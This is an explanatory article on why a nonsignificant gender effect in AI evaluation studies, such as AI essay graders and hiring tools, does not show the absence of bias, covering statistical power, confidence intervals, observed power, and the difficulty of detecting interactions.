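# Why a nonsignificant gender effect does not show that an AI evaluation is free of bias

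## What a gender-effect test in an AI study reports

A gender-effect test is a statistical test of whether a study's scores differ between men and women by more than chance would readily produce. Researchers use it in two kinds of AI evaluation study. In one, people rate an AI system. For instance, volunteers hear the same voice assistant speak with a male or a female voice and rate how much they trust it. In the other, the AI system rates people or their work, such as job applications, interview answers or school essays.

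A gender effect is any difference in a score that goes with the gender of the person or AI that receives it. Bias is a gender effect that remains when everything that ought to affect the score is equal. If the women in a sample wrote better essays than the men and a grader marked them accordingly, the scores would show a gender effect but no bias. A test that finds no clear sign of a gender effect does not show that a system is unbiased, though many authors draw that conclusion from it.

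### The null hypothesis and the p-value

In an invented study, an AI grader scores 50 essays on a ten-point scale, 25 by women and 25 by men. The women's essays average 7.0 and the men's 6.4. The standard deviation within each group, which measures how far scores typically lie from the group's average, is 1.5 points. The researchers care about essays in general, and a different 50 would have given a different gap. Some gap will arise by chance even if the grader scores women and men alike in the long run.

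Significance testing, which the statistician Ronald Fisher made popular in the 1920s, starts by assuming, for the sake of argument, that any observed difference is due to luck alone. Fisher called the assumption under test the null hypothesis. A typical example in *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (2026), a history of the method, is that a fertilizer does nothing for the harvest, so the true difference between treated and untreated plots is zero. The null hypothesis can also use a value other than zero, as when a drug researcher tests whether side effects exceed a tolerable level. In gender-effect tests, though, the null hypothesis is nearly always that the true gender effect is exactly zero.

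*Too Good to be False* (Hartgerink, Wicherts and van Assen, 2017) defines the p-value as the probability of the sample data, or more extreme data, if the null hypothesis is true. For the essays, the p-value is .16. If the true gap were zero and the researchers repeated the study many times with fresh essays, about 16 repetitions in 100 would show a gap of at least 0.6 points in either direction. This does not mean there is a 16% probability that the true gap is zero, because the calculation already assumes that it is.

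Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below .05 and nonsignificant otherwise. Fisher used .05 as a rule of thumb in his early writings. With 25 essays in each group and this much spread, the gap would have to be about 0.85 points for the grader's result to be significant.

The test can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a significant result when the true effect is zero, and a threshold of .05 limits these to 5% of studies with no true effect. A false negative is a nonsignificant result when a true effect exists. The threshold does not limit false negatives, whose frequency depends on the size of the true effect, the number of essays and the spread of the scores. These factors determine the study's power, which is its probability of giving a significant result if an effect of a given size exists.

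### Analysis of variance

Most AI evaluation studies with more than one condition report their gender test as part of an analysis of variance, which divides the variation between groups by the variation within them to get the F statistic. In the essay study, the average over all 50 essays is 6.7, and each group's average is 0.3 away from it. The variation between groups is the sum of that squared distance over the 50 essays, 50 × 0.3² = 4.5. The variation within groups is the squared standard deviation, 1.5² = 2.25. So F = 4.5 / 2.25 = 2.0.

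If the null hypothesis were true, both numbers would estimate the ordinary variation among essays, and F would tend to be near 1. With 50 essays, F must exceed about 4.04 to be significant. An F of 2.0 corresponds to the p-value of .16 above.

The procedure is more useful when a study varies two things at once. Suppose the first batch of essays was on a science topic, and the researchers add 25 essays by women and 25 by men about a personal experience. The design now has four cells, one for each combination of gender and topic, and the analysis gives a separate F for gender, for topic and for their interaction. The main effect of gender is the gap between women and men averaged over both topics. The interaction is the change in that gap from one topic to the other. The table shows two ways the averages might come out.

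| Outcome | Topic | Women | Men | Gap (women minus men) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: main effect of gender, no interaction | Science | 7.0 | 6.4 | +0.6 |
| | Personal | 7.4 | 6.8 | +0.6 |
| B: interaction, no main effect of gender | Science | 7.0 | 6.4 | +0.6 |
| | Personal | 6.4 | 7.0 | −0.6 |

In outcome A, the grader favours women by 0.6 points on both topics. In outcome B, it favours women by 0.6 points on one topic and men by 0.6 points on the other, so the average gap is zero and there is no main effect of gender, even though gender is associated with the score on both topics. Careful authors therefore report the interaction between gender and topic as well as the main effect.

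With the same spread of 1.5 points, the main effect in outcome A has an F of 4.0 and a p-value of .048, which is significant. The gap is 0.6 points, as in the smaller study, where the p-value was .16. Only the number of essays has changed, from 50 to 100. A p-value depends on both the size of an effect and the precision of the measurement, so readers cannot infer the size from the p-value alone.

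### From "not significant" to "no bias"

In the 50-essay study, the faulty inference would be: "There was no significant effect of gender, F(1, 48) = 2.00, p = .16, so the grader shows no gender bias." The numbers in brackets are the degrees of freedom, which reflect how many groups and essays were in the test. Authors often add a partial eta-squared, a measure of how much of the variation in scores is associated with gender, to show that the effect is small. The setting can be serious. For example, *Validating GenAI feedback in suicide prevention training*, a study of an AI that scores trainees' practice conversations, examined fairness partly by asking whether participants' characteristics influenced the scores.

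The sentence about the essays contains two separate inferences, one from a p-value above .05 to "gender has no effect on the scores" and another from "no effect on these scores" to "no bias".

Concluding "no effect" from the p-value is a statistical mistake. A p-value of .16 means that the data are reasonably compatible with a true gap of zero, which is only the value the researchers chose to test. The data are also compatible with many other gaps. The 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects that the data do not reject at the .05 level, runs from about −0.25 to +1.45 points. That range includes a grader that gives women almost a point and a half more than men and one that gives men a quarter of a point more.

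Even a perfectly measured gender effect of zero would not show that an AI grader is unbiased. Bias here means scoring equal work differently, and comparing group averages does not by itself hold the quality of the work equal. Suppose expert teachers judged the women's essays to be worth 7.0 on average and the men's 6.4, and the AI grader gave both groups 6.7. The gender effect would be zero, but the grader would be marking women down and men up for equal work. A test on the AI's scores alone could not detect this, however many essays it included. A zero gap on a science topic also does not establish how the grader treats personal essays, as outcome B shows.

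### Altman and Bland's warning

Greenland (2026), in *Reforming Statistics*, traces complaints about this mistake at least to 1906, when the statistician Karl Pearson warned that casual readers took a lack of significance for "a denial of all differentiation, and this may be disastrous". The best-known statement of the problem is *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995), a short note for doctors in the *British Medical Journal*. Altman and Bland objected to calling a clinical trial "negative" when its p-value was above .05, because the word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference between treatments, when usually it has only failed to show that there is one.

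Altman and Bland's main example is a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins, the drug octreotide and an injection procedure called sclerotherapy. The trial's own report included a calculation that it needed 1,800 patients, but it enrolled 100. With that number, Altman and Bland wrote, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result even if the difference its investigators thought worth finding existed. The chance is also 5% when there is no difference at all. A nonsignificant result was therefore about 95% likely in either case, so it could not help anyone tell which was true. The investigators nonetheless concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

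The note's second example is a set of 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots, mostly streptokinase, given to prevent another heart attack. Only five of the trials gave a significant result, but pooled together they showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Altman and Bland blame the nonsignificant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated the treatment's value. With an AI grader or hiring tool, the undetected effect would be a harm instead of a benefit, and a small harm could affect everyone the system scores.

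### How often researchers misread the result

Several groups have counted how often published authors report a nonsignificant result as no effect. Nearly all of this counting has been in psychology, which uses the same tests as AI evaluation studies. The most cited figure comes from a 2006 survey of articles in one psychology journal by Rink Hoekstra and three colleagues. Hartgerink and colleagues give it as about 60%. Aczel, Palfi and colleagues (2018) also report 60% in *Quantifying Support for the Null Hypothesis in Psychology*, and add that the rate did not improve after the American Psychological Association issued new guidance on reporting. Hoekstra (2015) later stressed in *Risk as an Explanatory Factor for Researchers’ Inferential Interpretations* that his group had counted leniently, marking only overly rigid conclusions as errors.

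Aczel and colleagues found 137 statements about an absent or nonsignificant effect in the abstracts of three leading psychology journals in 2015, and 72% of them treated the effect as absent. They then recalculated 63 of the underlying tests with Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit "no effect" than "some effect". Only two gave strong support to "no effect", and both came from studies with more than 300 participants. Most of the others gave moderate support under the standard settings, so the claims of no effect were not always wrong. But with a different assumption about how large real effects tend to be, only a quarter of the tests reached the moderate level.

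In the largest count, *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025) read the discussion sections of 599 articles published in ten journals in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 81% of articles that discuss a nonsignificant result treat it as showing no effect. About 58% do so in terms that clearly refer to people in general. Their model examples of this error include "Men do not have more self-control than women". Only about 5% of articles discussed the possibility that a real effect had gone undetected.

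The 81% is probably somewhat too high, because when an article contained several statements, the coders chose the one that best revealed the authors' understanding, and this was very often the mistaken one. Two coders working separately agreed on whether a statement was an error only 79% of the time. The 58% is the safer figure to cite for the claim that the error is normal practice. None of the 599 articles specified how small an effect would have to be not to matter, so it is hard to read "no effect" as shorthand for "an effect too small to matter".

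Murphy and colleagues also looked for improvement over time and found no significant change, but this does not rule one out. The odds of the error in 2021 were 0.78 times those in 2009, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.28, so the odds may have fallen by about half or risen by about a quarter.

Medical papers also misread nonsignificant results as showing no difference. Hemming, Javid and Taljaard (2022) found that this was common in reports of randomized trials in leading journals. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, in *Beyond “non-significant” results* (2026), called it one of the most widespread misreadings in the scientific literature. They estimated that it occurs in about half of research papers and conference presentations, according to Times Higher Education's *‘Flawed’ use of non-significant data ‘killing further research’* (2026). A reader who commented on that article thought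 the complaint was puritanical because trained scientists can look at the numbers and ignore the phrasing. Tomek replied that this works only for people who have the original paper in front of them. Later papers repeat "there was no difference" without the numbers, which makes the claim hard to check.

A nonsignificant result does not reliably mean that the true effect is zero. Hartgerink and colleagues examined nonsignificant results in articles from eight major psychology journals. If every true effect were zero, the p-values would be spread evenly between .05 and 1, whereas real effects would make low values more common. Two out of three articles with nonsignificant results showed signs of at least one false negative. They then looked at gender effects separately, because gender is usually a background variable in psychology and researchers have little reason to influence its p-value either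 way. The nonsignificant gender results also contained evidence of real effects. The method cannot identify which results were wrong or how large the missed effects were. The data came from psychology experiments, not AI systems, but the tests were of the same kind and on the same variable.

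## Statistical power and what a nonsignificant result rules out

The evidence from psychology journals does not show which nonsignificant gender results are false negatives, but a study's power shows how likely the study was to miss a gender effect of a given size. Researchers can calculate power before they collect data.

### The power of the essay study

In the invented study, an AI grader scores 25 essays by women and 25 by men. Suppose that the two sets are equally good, so any true gap in scores is bias, and that the grader favours women by 0.45 points. The standard deviation within each group is 1.5 points, so d = 0.45 / 1.5 = 0.3.

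The observed gap will differ from 0.45 because each batch of essays is different. Its typical distance from the true gap is the standard error, which for two groups of n essays is the standard deviation times √(2/n). Here that is 1.5 × √(2/25) = 0.42 points. With 50 essays, the observed gap is significant only if it is at least 2.01 standard errors, or 0.85 points, from zero.

The observed gap in a batch must therefore exceed the true gap by at least 0.40 points, or 0.95 standard errors, to be significant in the right direction. The chance of this is about 17% under a normal distribution, or 18% under an exact calculation that allows for uncertainty in the standard deviation. The study would miss this bias 82 times in 100. When it did detect the bias, it would exaggerate its size, because the smallest significant gap, 0.85 points, is almost twice the true one.

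The same reasoning gives the sample size for a power of 80%. In a normal distribution, 80% of values lie above the point 0.84 standard deviations below the centre. In large samples the cut-off for significance is 1.96 standard errors, so the true gap must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. Measured in standard deviations, the standard error is √(2/n). Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

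n = 2 × (2.80 / d)² ≈ 15.7 / d²

For d = 0.3 this is about 175 essays per group, or 350 in all. Because d is squared, detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many essays. The table gives exact values for a two-sided test at the .05 level.

| True gap (d) | Gap in essay points | Power with 25 per group | Power with 100 per group | Power with 400 per group | Needed per group for 80% power |
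|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 6% | 11% | 29% | 1,571 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 | 11% | 29% | 81% | 394 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 18% | 56% | 99% | 176 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 41% | 94% | over 99% | 64 |
| 0.8 | 1.20 | 79% | over 99% | over 99% | 26 |

Published studies are often closer to the left of this table than the right. The median sample in the psychology journals that Hartgerink and colleagues examined was about 62 people. With two equal groups, a study of that size has about 21% power to detect d = 0.3 and 12% power to detect d = 0.2. Medical trials have had the same problem. Altman and Bland cite a review of 71 trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* with p-values above .1, only 30% of which had 90% power to detect even a 50% difference between the treatments' effects.

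The figures in the table are for a single comparison of two groups. Power is usually much lower for an interaction, and corrections for testing many outcomes reduce it further.

### How far a nonsignificant result should move belief

Suppose we test 200 AI graders with 25 essays per group, and 100 of the graders have no bias while the other 100 have a bias of d = 0.3. At the .05 threshold, about five of the unbiased graders give false positives, and the other 95 give nonsignificant results. About 82 of the biased graders also give nonsignificant results. Of these 177 graders, 95 are unbiased, so a nonsignificant result raises the probability that a grader is unbiased only from 50% to 54%.

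With 175 essays per group, 95 unbiased graders and 20 biased ones pass. A grader that passes then has a 95 / 115, or 83%, chance of being unbiased.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that there is no bias after a nonsignificant result at the .05 level are the odds beforehand multiplied by (1 − .05) / (1 − power). The multiplier is 1.16 at 18% power and 4.75 at 80% power. In the bleeding trial that Altman and Bland criticised, power was 5%, so the multiplier was 1.

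The starting odds matter too. Someone who thinks there is only a 20% chance that a grader is unbiased should move to 22% after a nonsignificant result from the small study and 54% after one from the large study. So even with 80% power, a nonsignificant result can leave a nearly even chance that the grader is biased.

One simplification in the calculation is that it allows only two possibilities, a bias of exactly zero and a bias of exactly 0.3. Real gender effects can take any value, and some statisticians doubt that any effect is exactly zero. Murphy and colleagues quote John Tukey's remark that two effects "are always different—for some decimal place". The evidence against a smaller bias is much weaker. If the alternative is d = 0.1, the study with 175 essays per group raises the probability of no bias from 50% to only 53%.

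The label "nonsignificant" also leaves out how large the p-value was. When Aczel and colleagues compared p-values with Bayes factors for published nonsignificant tests, support for "no effect" rose with the p-value up to about .3 and then levelled off, so a very high p-value was not much stronger evidence than one near .3. Sample size also mattered. Of the 16 tests that gave only weak support to "no effect", 13 came from studies with fewer than 35 participants.

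### The confidence interval for a gender gap

A confidence interval shows which gaps a study has ruled out. Suppose the 50-essay study finds that women score 0.15 points higher than men, a gap of 0.1 standard deviations, with a p-value of about .72. The margin of error is about 1.96 standard errors, or 1.96 × √(2/25) ≈ 0.55 standard deviations, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.45 to +0.65. The high p-value does not show that the grader treats both groups alike, because the data are compatible with a grader that favours men by almost half a standard deviation and with one that favours women by nearly two-thirds of one.

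Suppose another team tests a different grader with 2,500 essays per group and finds a gap of 0.01 standard deviations. The p-value is again about .72, but the interval runs from −0.045 to +0.065, which rules out every gap that most people would worry about. The p-values alone don't distinguish the two studies, but the intervals show separately how large each gap is and how precisely it was measured.

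A higher p-value can come with weaker evidence against a large gap, as in an experiment on student writing. Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, asked 123 undergraduates to write career plans for a fictional graduate. Some read a biography of a man, and others read the same biography with a woman's name and pronouns. One group of students wrote alone, another had help from a language model given neutral instructions, and a third had help from a model told to stereotype. A classifier measured the share of sentences in each plan that described the graduate as driven and independent.

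Among students who used the neutral model, essays about men scored 0.032 higher than essays about women (p = .49, from 21 and 20 essays). Hossain and colleagues took this to suggest that neutral assistance does not introduce stereotyping. Their interval for the gap runs from −0.054 to +0.122, which includes the significant gap of +0.117 among students who wrote without AI. The result is therefore consistent with a neutral model that removes the students' own stereotyping or leaves it unchanged.

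The researchers had also asked the neutral model to write 400 essays about men and 400 about women on its own. The gap in those essays was 0.019, with an interval of about −0.004 to +0.042, calculated from the published test statistic. That interval excludes gaps that the student data leave open, including some almost three times as large as its upper end. It does so even though the p-value of .105 is much lower than the students' .49 and may look worse for the claim of no gap.

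Hossain and colleagues interpret a second nonsignificant result from the same study in two conflicting ways. Of the 40 students who wrote alone, 18 recommended a job that matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender, compared with 16 of the 41 who used the neutral model (p = .656). They say in one place that this confirms the two conditions are equivalent, and suggest in another that a neutral model may reduce stereotyping. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 27 percentage points lower with the neutral model to 15 points higher, so the data establish neither claim.

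### Why observed power adds nothing

After a nonsignificant result, some researchers calculate the study's power assuming that the true gap equals the gap they observed. This is called observed power, and statistical packages such as SPSS report it alongside the test. Its advocates argue that a nonsignificant result with high observed power supports the null hypothesis.

Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, showed that this cannot work, because the p-value completely determines observed power, which therefore adds no information. In an ordinary comparison of two averages, a result exactly at the .05 threshold has an observed power of about 50%, and any larger p-value gives a lower figure, so a nonsignificant result never has the high observed power that advocates hope for. The original essay study, with p = .16, has an observed power of about 28%, and the study with the gap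 of 0.1 has 6%.

Hoenig and Heisey also found a contradiction in the reasoning, which they call the power approach paradox. Suppose two graders each give women 0.6 points more than men on average, with 25 essays per group. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points for the first grader and 3 points for the second, which gives p-values of .16 and .48. The first study had more power to detect a one-point gap (64% against 21%), so by the power argument its nonsignificant result is better evidence that there is no gap. But its lower p-value means that its data fit "no gap" less well.

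The first study's confidence interval runs from −0.25 to +1.45 points, and the second's runs from −1.1 to +2.3. The first interval is narrower, so it rules out more large gaps, but zero lies closer to its edge.

Not every power calculation done after a study makes this mistake. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, objects to treating every calculation made before a study as sound and every one made afterwards as suspect. It cites a 2024 warning by Giner-Sorolla and colleagues against extending the criticism of observed power to all power analyses done after data collection. The objection is fair, because the error comes from using the gap observed in the study as the true gap, not from when the calculation is done. An earlier post on the same blog, *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016), defends other uses of observed effect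 sizes but agrees that observed power is often uninformative for a single test.

### Sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity power analysis avoids the problem because it does not use the observed gap. In *Sample Size Justification*, Lakens explains that the researcher fixes the sample size, significance threshold and desired power, then solves for the gap the study could detect with that power. With 25 essays per group and 80% power, that gap is about d = 0.8, or 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. A report of "no significant gender effect (the study had 80% power only for gaps of 1.2 points or more)" would give readers a much better idea of what the test could have found.

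Lakens suggests judging such numbers by comparing them with known effects. With 15 people per group and an observed difference of zero, the interval is about ±0.72 standard deviations. Effects of that size in psychology include the finding that "people become aggressive when they are provoked". Ruling out an effect that large adds little, since people would probably have noticed it without a study.

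Hossain and colleagues report a power analysis in an appendix. Their neutral condition had 80% power only for gaps of d = 0.875 or more, and they estimate that detecting a gap of 0.5 would take about 63 essays per gender in each condition. They conclude that the nonsignificant result reflects low power "rather than absent bias". This overstates the case for bias, because a nonsignificant result from a low-power test is compatible with either bias or no bias.

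In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) audited five language models that rated, approved or ranked fictitious job applicants, borrowers and patients, varying only the names. They compared racial groups, but the statistical problem is the same for gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction. They argue that a null result means nothing unless we know the smallest effect the study could detect, and they report that theirs could detect effects as small as 0.22 standard deviations at worst.

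They also planted disparities of known size in the patient rankings and checked whether the analysis recovered them. The analysis estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, with an interval from 0.33 to 0.62. It estimated a disparity of 0.10 as 0.08, but the interval ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so it could not distinguish that disparity from zero. This checks power without relying on the assumptions of a formula.

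Vohra and Ravikiran's first interval for the hiring rankings, −0.15 to +0.20 positions, was too wide to exclude a disparity that an earlier study had reported, so they collected more data. The new interval was −0.044 to +0.060. They did not collect extra data for the lending and triage rankings, and they say they neither detected nor excluded a penalty of the published size there.

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) recommends that researchers planning a study first choose the smallest effect of interest, then calculate the sample size from it, and describe a null result from a smaller sample as underpowered. These guidelines concern probes, which are simple classifiers used to detect signs of bias in a model's internal activity.

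A sensitivity analysis describes what the design could detect and does not account for the observed data. A 2024 blog review of Hoenig and Heisey's article, *“The Abuse of Power” by J. M. Hoenig and D. M. Heisey*, calls the detectable effect a decent rough guide to the uncertainty in a nonsignificant result but considers the confidence interval much better. The interval should therefore take priority once the data are in.

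### When acting as if there is no bias is reasonable

Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson's theory of testing, developed in the 1930s, provides a respectable case for accepting the null hypothesis after a nonsignificant result. In their framework, a test is a rule for choosing between actions and is judged by how rarely it leads to the wrong one. Neyman wrote in 1957, in a passage that the textbook chapter *Using p-values to test a hypothesis* reproduces, that serious research should provide grounds for choosing among "several contemplated courses of action". A school deciding whether to adopt an AI grader has to choose and cannot wait for proof that the bias is exactly zero.

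Suppose the school decides that a bias of d = 0.3 is the smallest that would change its decision. It tests each candidate grader with 175 essays per group and adopts the graders whose results are nonsignificant. In the long run, it will reject 5% of unbiased graders and adopt 20% of graders with a bias of 0.3. With about 290 essays per group, it would adopt only 5% of the graders with that bias. The rule is sound if the school accepts those error rates, chose the effect size and sample size before testing, and tested essays like the ones the grader will mark.

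Lakens points out that the usual target of 80% power has no solid justification, and a school worried about unfair marks might well want a larger sample than that target requires. Hoenig and Heisey make a similar point about public health and regulation, where wrongly concluding that there is no difference is often the more serious mistake.

Error Statistics' *Neyman, Power, and Severity* (2014), a post on the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, quotes Neyman's 1955 reply to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Neyman wrote that when a test has little chance of detecting a discrepancy, its failure to reject the null hypothesis is not "anything like a confirmation" of it. He added that the situation would be radically different if the power were, for example, greater than 0.95.

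A test has high power only for effects of a certain size or larger. With 175 essays per group, the school's test has 80% power for d = 0.3 but only 15% for d = 0.1, so the school would adopt 85% of graders with the smaller bias. After a nonsignificant result, the school can reasonably act as if there is no bias of 0.3 or more, but not as if there is no bias at all. A researcher who writes "no bias" in the abstract leaves out the effect size that made the decision reasonable.

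A nonsignificant result can fail to rule out a gap that the test had high power to detect. Suppose the school observes a gap of 0.2 standard deviations with 175 essays per group. The result is nonsignificant (p = .06), and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to +0.41. The test had 96% power to detect a gap of 0.4, but the interval still includes 0.4. Hoenig and Heisey use a similar example to show that such a gap is not an upper limit on the true gap.

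Power reasoning can also be too cautious. Mayo (2019) describes a test with a standard error of 1 and a cut-off of 2, which has only 16% power against a true value of 1. By the power rule, no nonsignificant result from this test could justify concluding that the true value is below 1. But an observed value of −1 would be good evidence for that conclusion, because it is two standard errors below 1.

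Mayo's remedy, which she developed with the economist Aris Spanos, uses the observed result in place of the cut-off. *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction* (Mayo and Spanos, 2006) describes this approach, called severe testing. To assess the claim that a grader's bias is below 0.3, researchers calculate how often a study would find a larger gap than the observed one if the bias were exactly 0.3. With 175 essays per group, the result is about 83% for an observed gap of 0.2 and about 97% for an observed gap of 0.1, although the test's power is 80% in both cases. With 25 essays per group and an observed gap of 0.1, the result is only 76%.

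## Why interaction tests miss real differences

A nonsignificant interaction between gender and another factor, such as the type of job, is usually weaker evidence of no effect than a nonsignificant main effect of gender from the same study, because interactions are harder to measure precisely and tend to be smaller. Yet when both are nonsignificant, researchers often conclude that gender made no difference under any condition.

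### The factor of 16

In a 2018 blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, the statistician Andrew Gelman derived the factor of 16 from some algebra and an assumption about how large interactions usually are.

Suppose an AI tool scores N job applications, half from women and half from men, and the scores have a standard deviation of σ within each group. By the formula in the previous section, the standard error of the main effect of gender is

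σ × √(2/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

Now suppose that half of each group applied for one job and half for another. The interaction is the gender gap in one job minus the gap in the other, so it involves four averages of N/4 scores each. Each average has a variance of σ²/(N/4), and the variances of independent averages add even when we subtract one average from another. The standard error of the interaction is therefore

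√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

which is twice as large.

Gelman assumes that a typical interaction is half the size of the main effect. If the tool marks women down by 0.20 standard deviations on average, the gap would be 0.25 in one job and 0.15 in the other, a difference of 0.10. The interaction is half as large as the main effect and its standard error is twice as large, so the ratio of the effect to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction with the same power takes 4² = 16 times as many applications.

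If a study has 80% power to detect a main effect, the true effect is 2.8 standard errors from zero. An interaction half as large, with twice the standard error, is only 0.7 standard errors from zero, so the chance of a significant result is about 10%. By the Bayes' rule calculation in the previous section, a nonsignificant result at that power raises the probability of no interaction from 50% to only about 51%.

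The few interactions that reach significance have exaggerated estimates. In Gelman's simulation, their average was more than three times the true size. He was mainly warning researchers who fail to find a main effect and then search the interactions for something to report.

The interaction test has even less power when the groups are unequal in size. *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) gives the variance of an interaction as 4σ²/(p(1 − p)N), where p is the share of the sample in one of the subgroups. With equal numbers of women and men, this is 16σ²/N, as above. If 20% of the applicants are women, it is 25σ²/N, and the study needs 56% more applications for the same power.

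### A hiring tool and two jobs

Whether a test detects an interaction depends on the interaction's shape as much as on the sample size. Suppose an AI hiring tool scores 400 equally good applications, 100 from women and 100 from men for a mechanic's job, and the same numbers for a nurse's job. The tool scores women 0.3 standard deviations lower than men for the mechanic's job and 0.3 higher for the nurse's job.

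As in outcome B of the essay example, the main effect of gender is exactly zero, so a test of it will be nonsignificant 95 times in 100, even with a million applications. A résumé study described later also had an average gap near zero. The interaction is 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2, so the study has 85% power to detect it, compared with 56% power to detect the bias in either job alone.

The result changes if the tool marks women down in both jobs, but less for nurses. In the table, the gap for mechanics stays at −0.3, and all gaps are women minus men in standard deviations.

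| Gap for nurses | Main effect | Interaction | Power for main effect (400 applications) | Power for interaction (400 applications) | Applications needed for 80% power on the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.3 (reversed) | 0 | 0.6 | none to detect | 85% | 350 |
| 0 (gone) | −0.15 | 0.3 | 32% | 32% | 1,400 |
| −0.15 (halved) | −0.225 | 0.15 | 61% | 12% | 5,600 |
| −0.2 (a third smaller) | −0.25 | 0.1 | 70% | 8% | 12,600 |

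When the gender gap for nurses is half the gap for mechanics, the study has an 88% chance of missing the difference. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that the gender gap does not depend on the type of job.

Suppose the study of 400 applications estimated both the main effect and the interaction at exactly zero. The 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.2 for the main effect but ±0.39 for the interaction. An interaction of 0.39 with no main effect means a gap of about 0.2 against women in one job and 0.2 in their favour in the other, so the study could not rule out opposite biases of that size.

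Drug trials have the same problem when researchers test whether a treatment works equally well in different groups of patients. Tanniou, van der Tweel and colleagues (2016), in *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials*, warn that because few trials have the power to detect interactions, the tests may give "a false sense of consistency". They also point out that for yes-or-no outcomes, whether there is an interaction can depend on the scale. Suppose the hiring tool shortlists 20% of women and 25% of men for one job, and 40% of women and 50% of men for another. There is no interaction on the ratio scale, because women's rate is 80% of men's in both jobs, but there is one on the difference scale, because the gap is 5 percentage points in the first job and 10 in the second. Researchers should choose the scale before they see the data, according to whether relative or absolute gaps matter.

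### How many people published studies have

Gelman's factor depends on his assumption about typical sizes. The behavioural scientist Uri Simonsohn avoided that assumption in *No-way interactions* (2014), a post on the blog Data Colada, by starting from a common sequence of studies in which Study 1 shows an effect and Study 2 tests whether some change removes it. For example, Study 1 might find that people trust an assistant more when it has a male voice, and Study 2 might test whether explaining how the assistant works removes the gap.

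If a change completely removes the gap found in Study 1, the interaction in Study 2 is as large as that gap. But estimating the interaction involves four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance, so each cell needs twice as many people for the same power. There are also twice as many cells, so if Study 1 had 100 people, Study 2 needs 400. If the researchers keep the cells at their original size, power falls from 80% to 51%. If the change removes only 70% of the gap, they need 800 people. Testing whether a third factor removes the interaction takes 1,600.

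Simonsohn's example was a 1988 paper by Fritz Strack and colleagues, in which people found cartoons funnier while holding a pen with their teeth than with their lips. The first study had 31 people per cell. The second tested whether the effect shrank when people held the pen only after seeing the cartoons. It needed at least 62 people per cell but had 21. The interaction was nonsignificant, and by Simonsohn's account Strack and colleagues took this to show no effect and to support their theory.

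In *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, Sommet, Weissman and colleagues (2023) sorted interactions into 12 types, according to whether an effect reverses, disappears or only shrinks and how large it is in each condition. They then examined 159 studies from recent articles in influential psychology journals and found that the median power to detect an interaction of typical size was 18%. At least half of these studies would therefore miss a typical interaction more than four times in five.

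*In Search of the Lost Interaction* (Schweizer and Köppel, 2025) summarises the sample sizes that Sommet and colleagues recommend for 80% power: 256 people for a typical reversal, 1,024 for an effect that disappears and 5,575 for one that shrinks. These totals assume that a typical reversal is as large as the median main effect, a disappearance is half as large, and a partial reduction is between a quarter and a fifth as large. If real interactions are larger, the recommended samples are larger than necessary and the 18% power estimate is too low.

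In an earlier simulation study of clinical trials, *Subgroup analyses in randomised controlled trials*, Brookes, Whitley and colleagues (2001) found similar ratios. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall effect took four times the sample needed to detect the overall effect itself, and detecting an interaction less than a fifth as large took at least 100 times. They advised caution when subgroups appear not to differ, unless the researchers had planned the trial's size with interactions in mind.

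### The case that interactions are no harder to detect

Some researchers think these warnings have gone too far. *Is it really difficult to detect interactions?*, a tutorial by Rik Henson of the MRC CBU, a brain-research unit in Cambridge, simulates an experiment with two factors and 40 people. When the two main effects and the interaction were the same size, the power to detect each was about 35%.

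In the essay grader example from the first section, every cell average lies 0.3 points from the average for its topic, both in outcome A, where the gender gap was the same on both topics, and in outcome B, where it reversed. With 100 essays, the interaction in outcome B therefore has the same F and p-value as the main effect in outcome A.

This is consistent with the factor of 16 because Henson and Gelman measure size differently. Henson uses effect coding, in which women count as +1 and men as −1, and the two topics are coded the same way. An effect's size is then how far it moves each cell from the average. Gelman measures an interaction as the difference between two gaps, which is 1.2 points in outcome B. An interaction equal to the main effect on Henson's scale is twice as large as the main effect on Gelman's, and Gelman wrote in a 2023 follow-up post that the two then need the same sample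 size. An interaction half as large as the main effect on Gelman's scale is only a quarter as large on Henson's.

Schweizer and Köppel object to the assumption that interactions must be smaller than main effects. They cite an example by Lakens in which two studies have the same sample size and the same largest gap, but the one where the gap reverses has nearly three times the power of the one where it does not. The table for the hiring tool shows the same ratio, with power of 85% against 32%.

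Both sides agree on the arithmetic, and they agree that reversals can be fairly easy to detect while partial reductions take very large samples. They disagree about how often each kind occurs, though Henson concedes that interactions may be smaller than main effects in many fields. A null interaction in an AI evaluation study can therefore be decent evidence against a large reversal but provide almost no evidence about whether bias is somewhat worse in one condition than in another.

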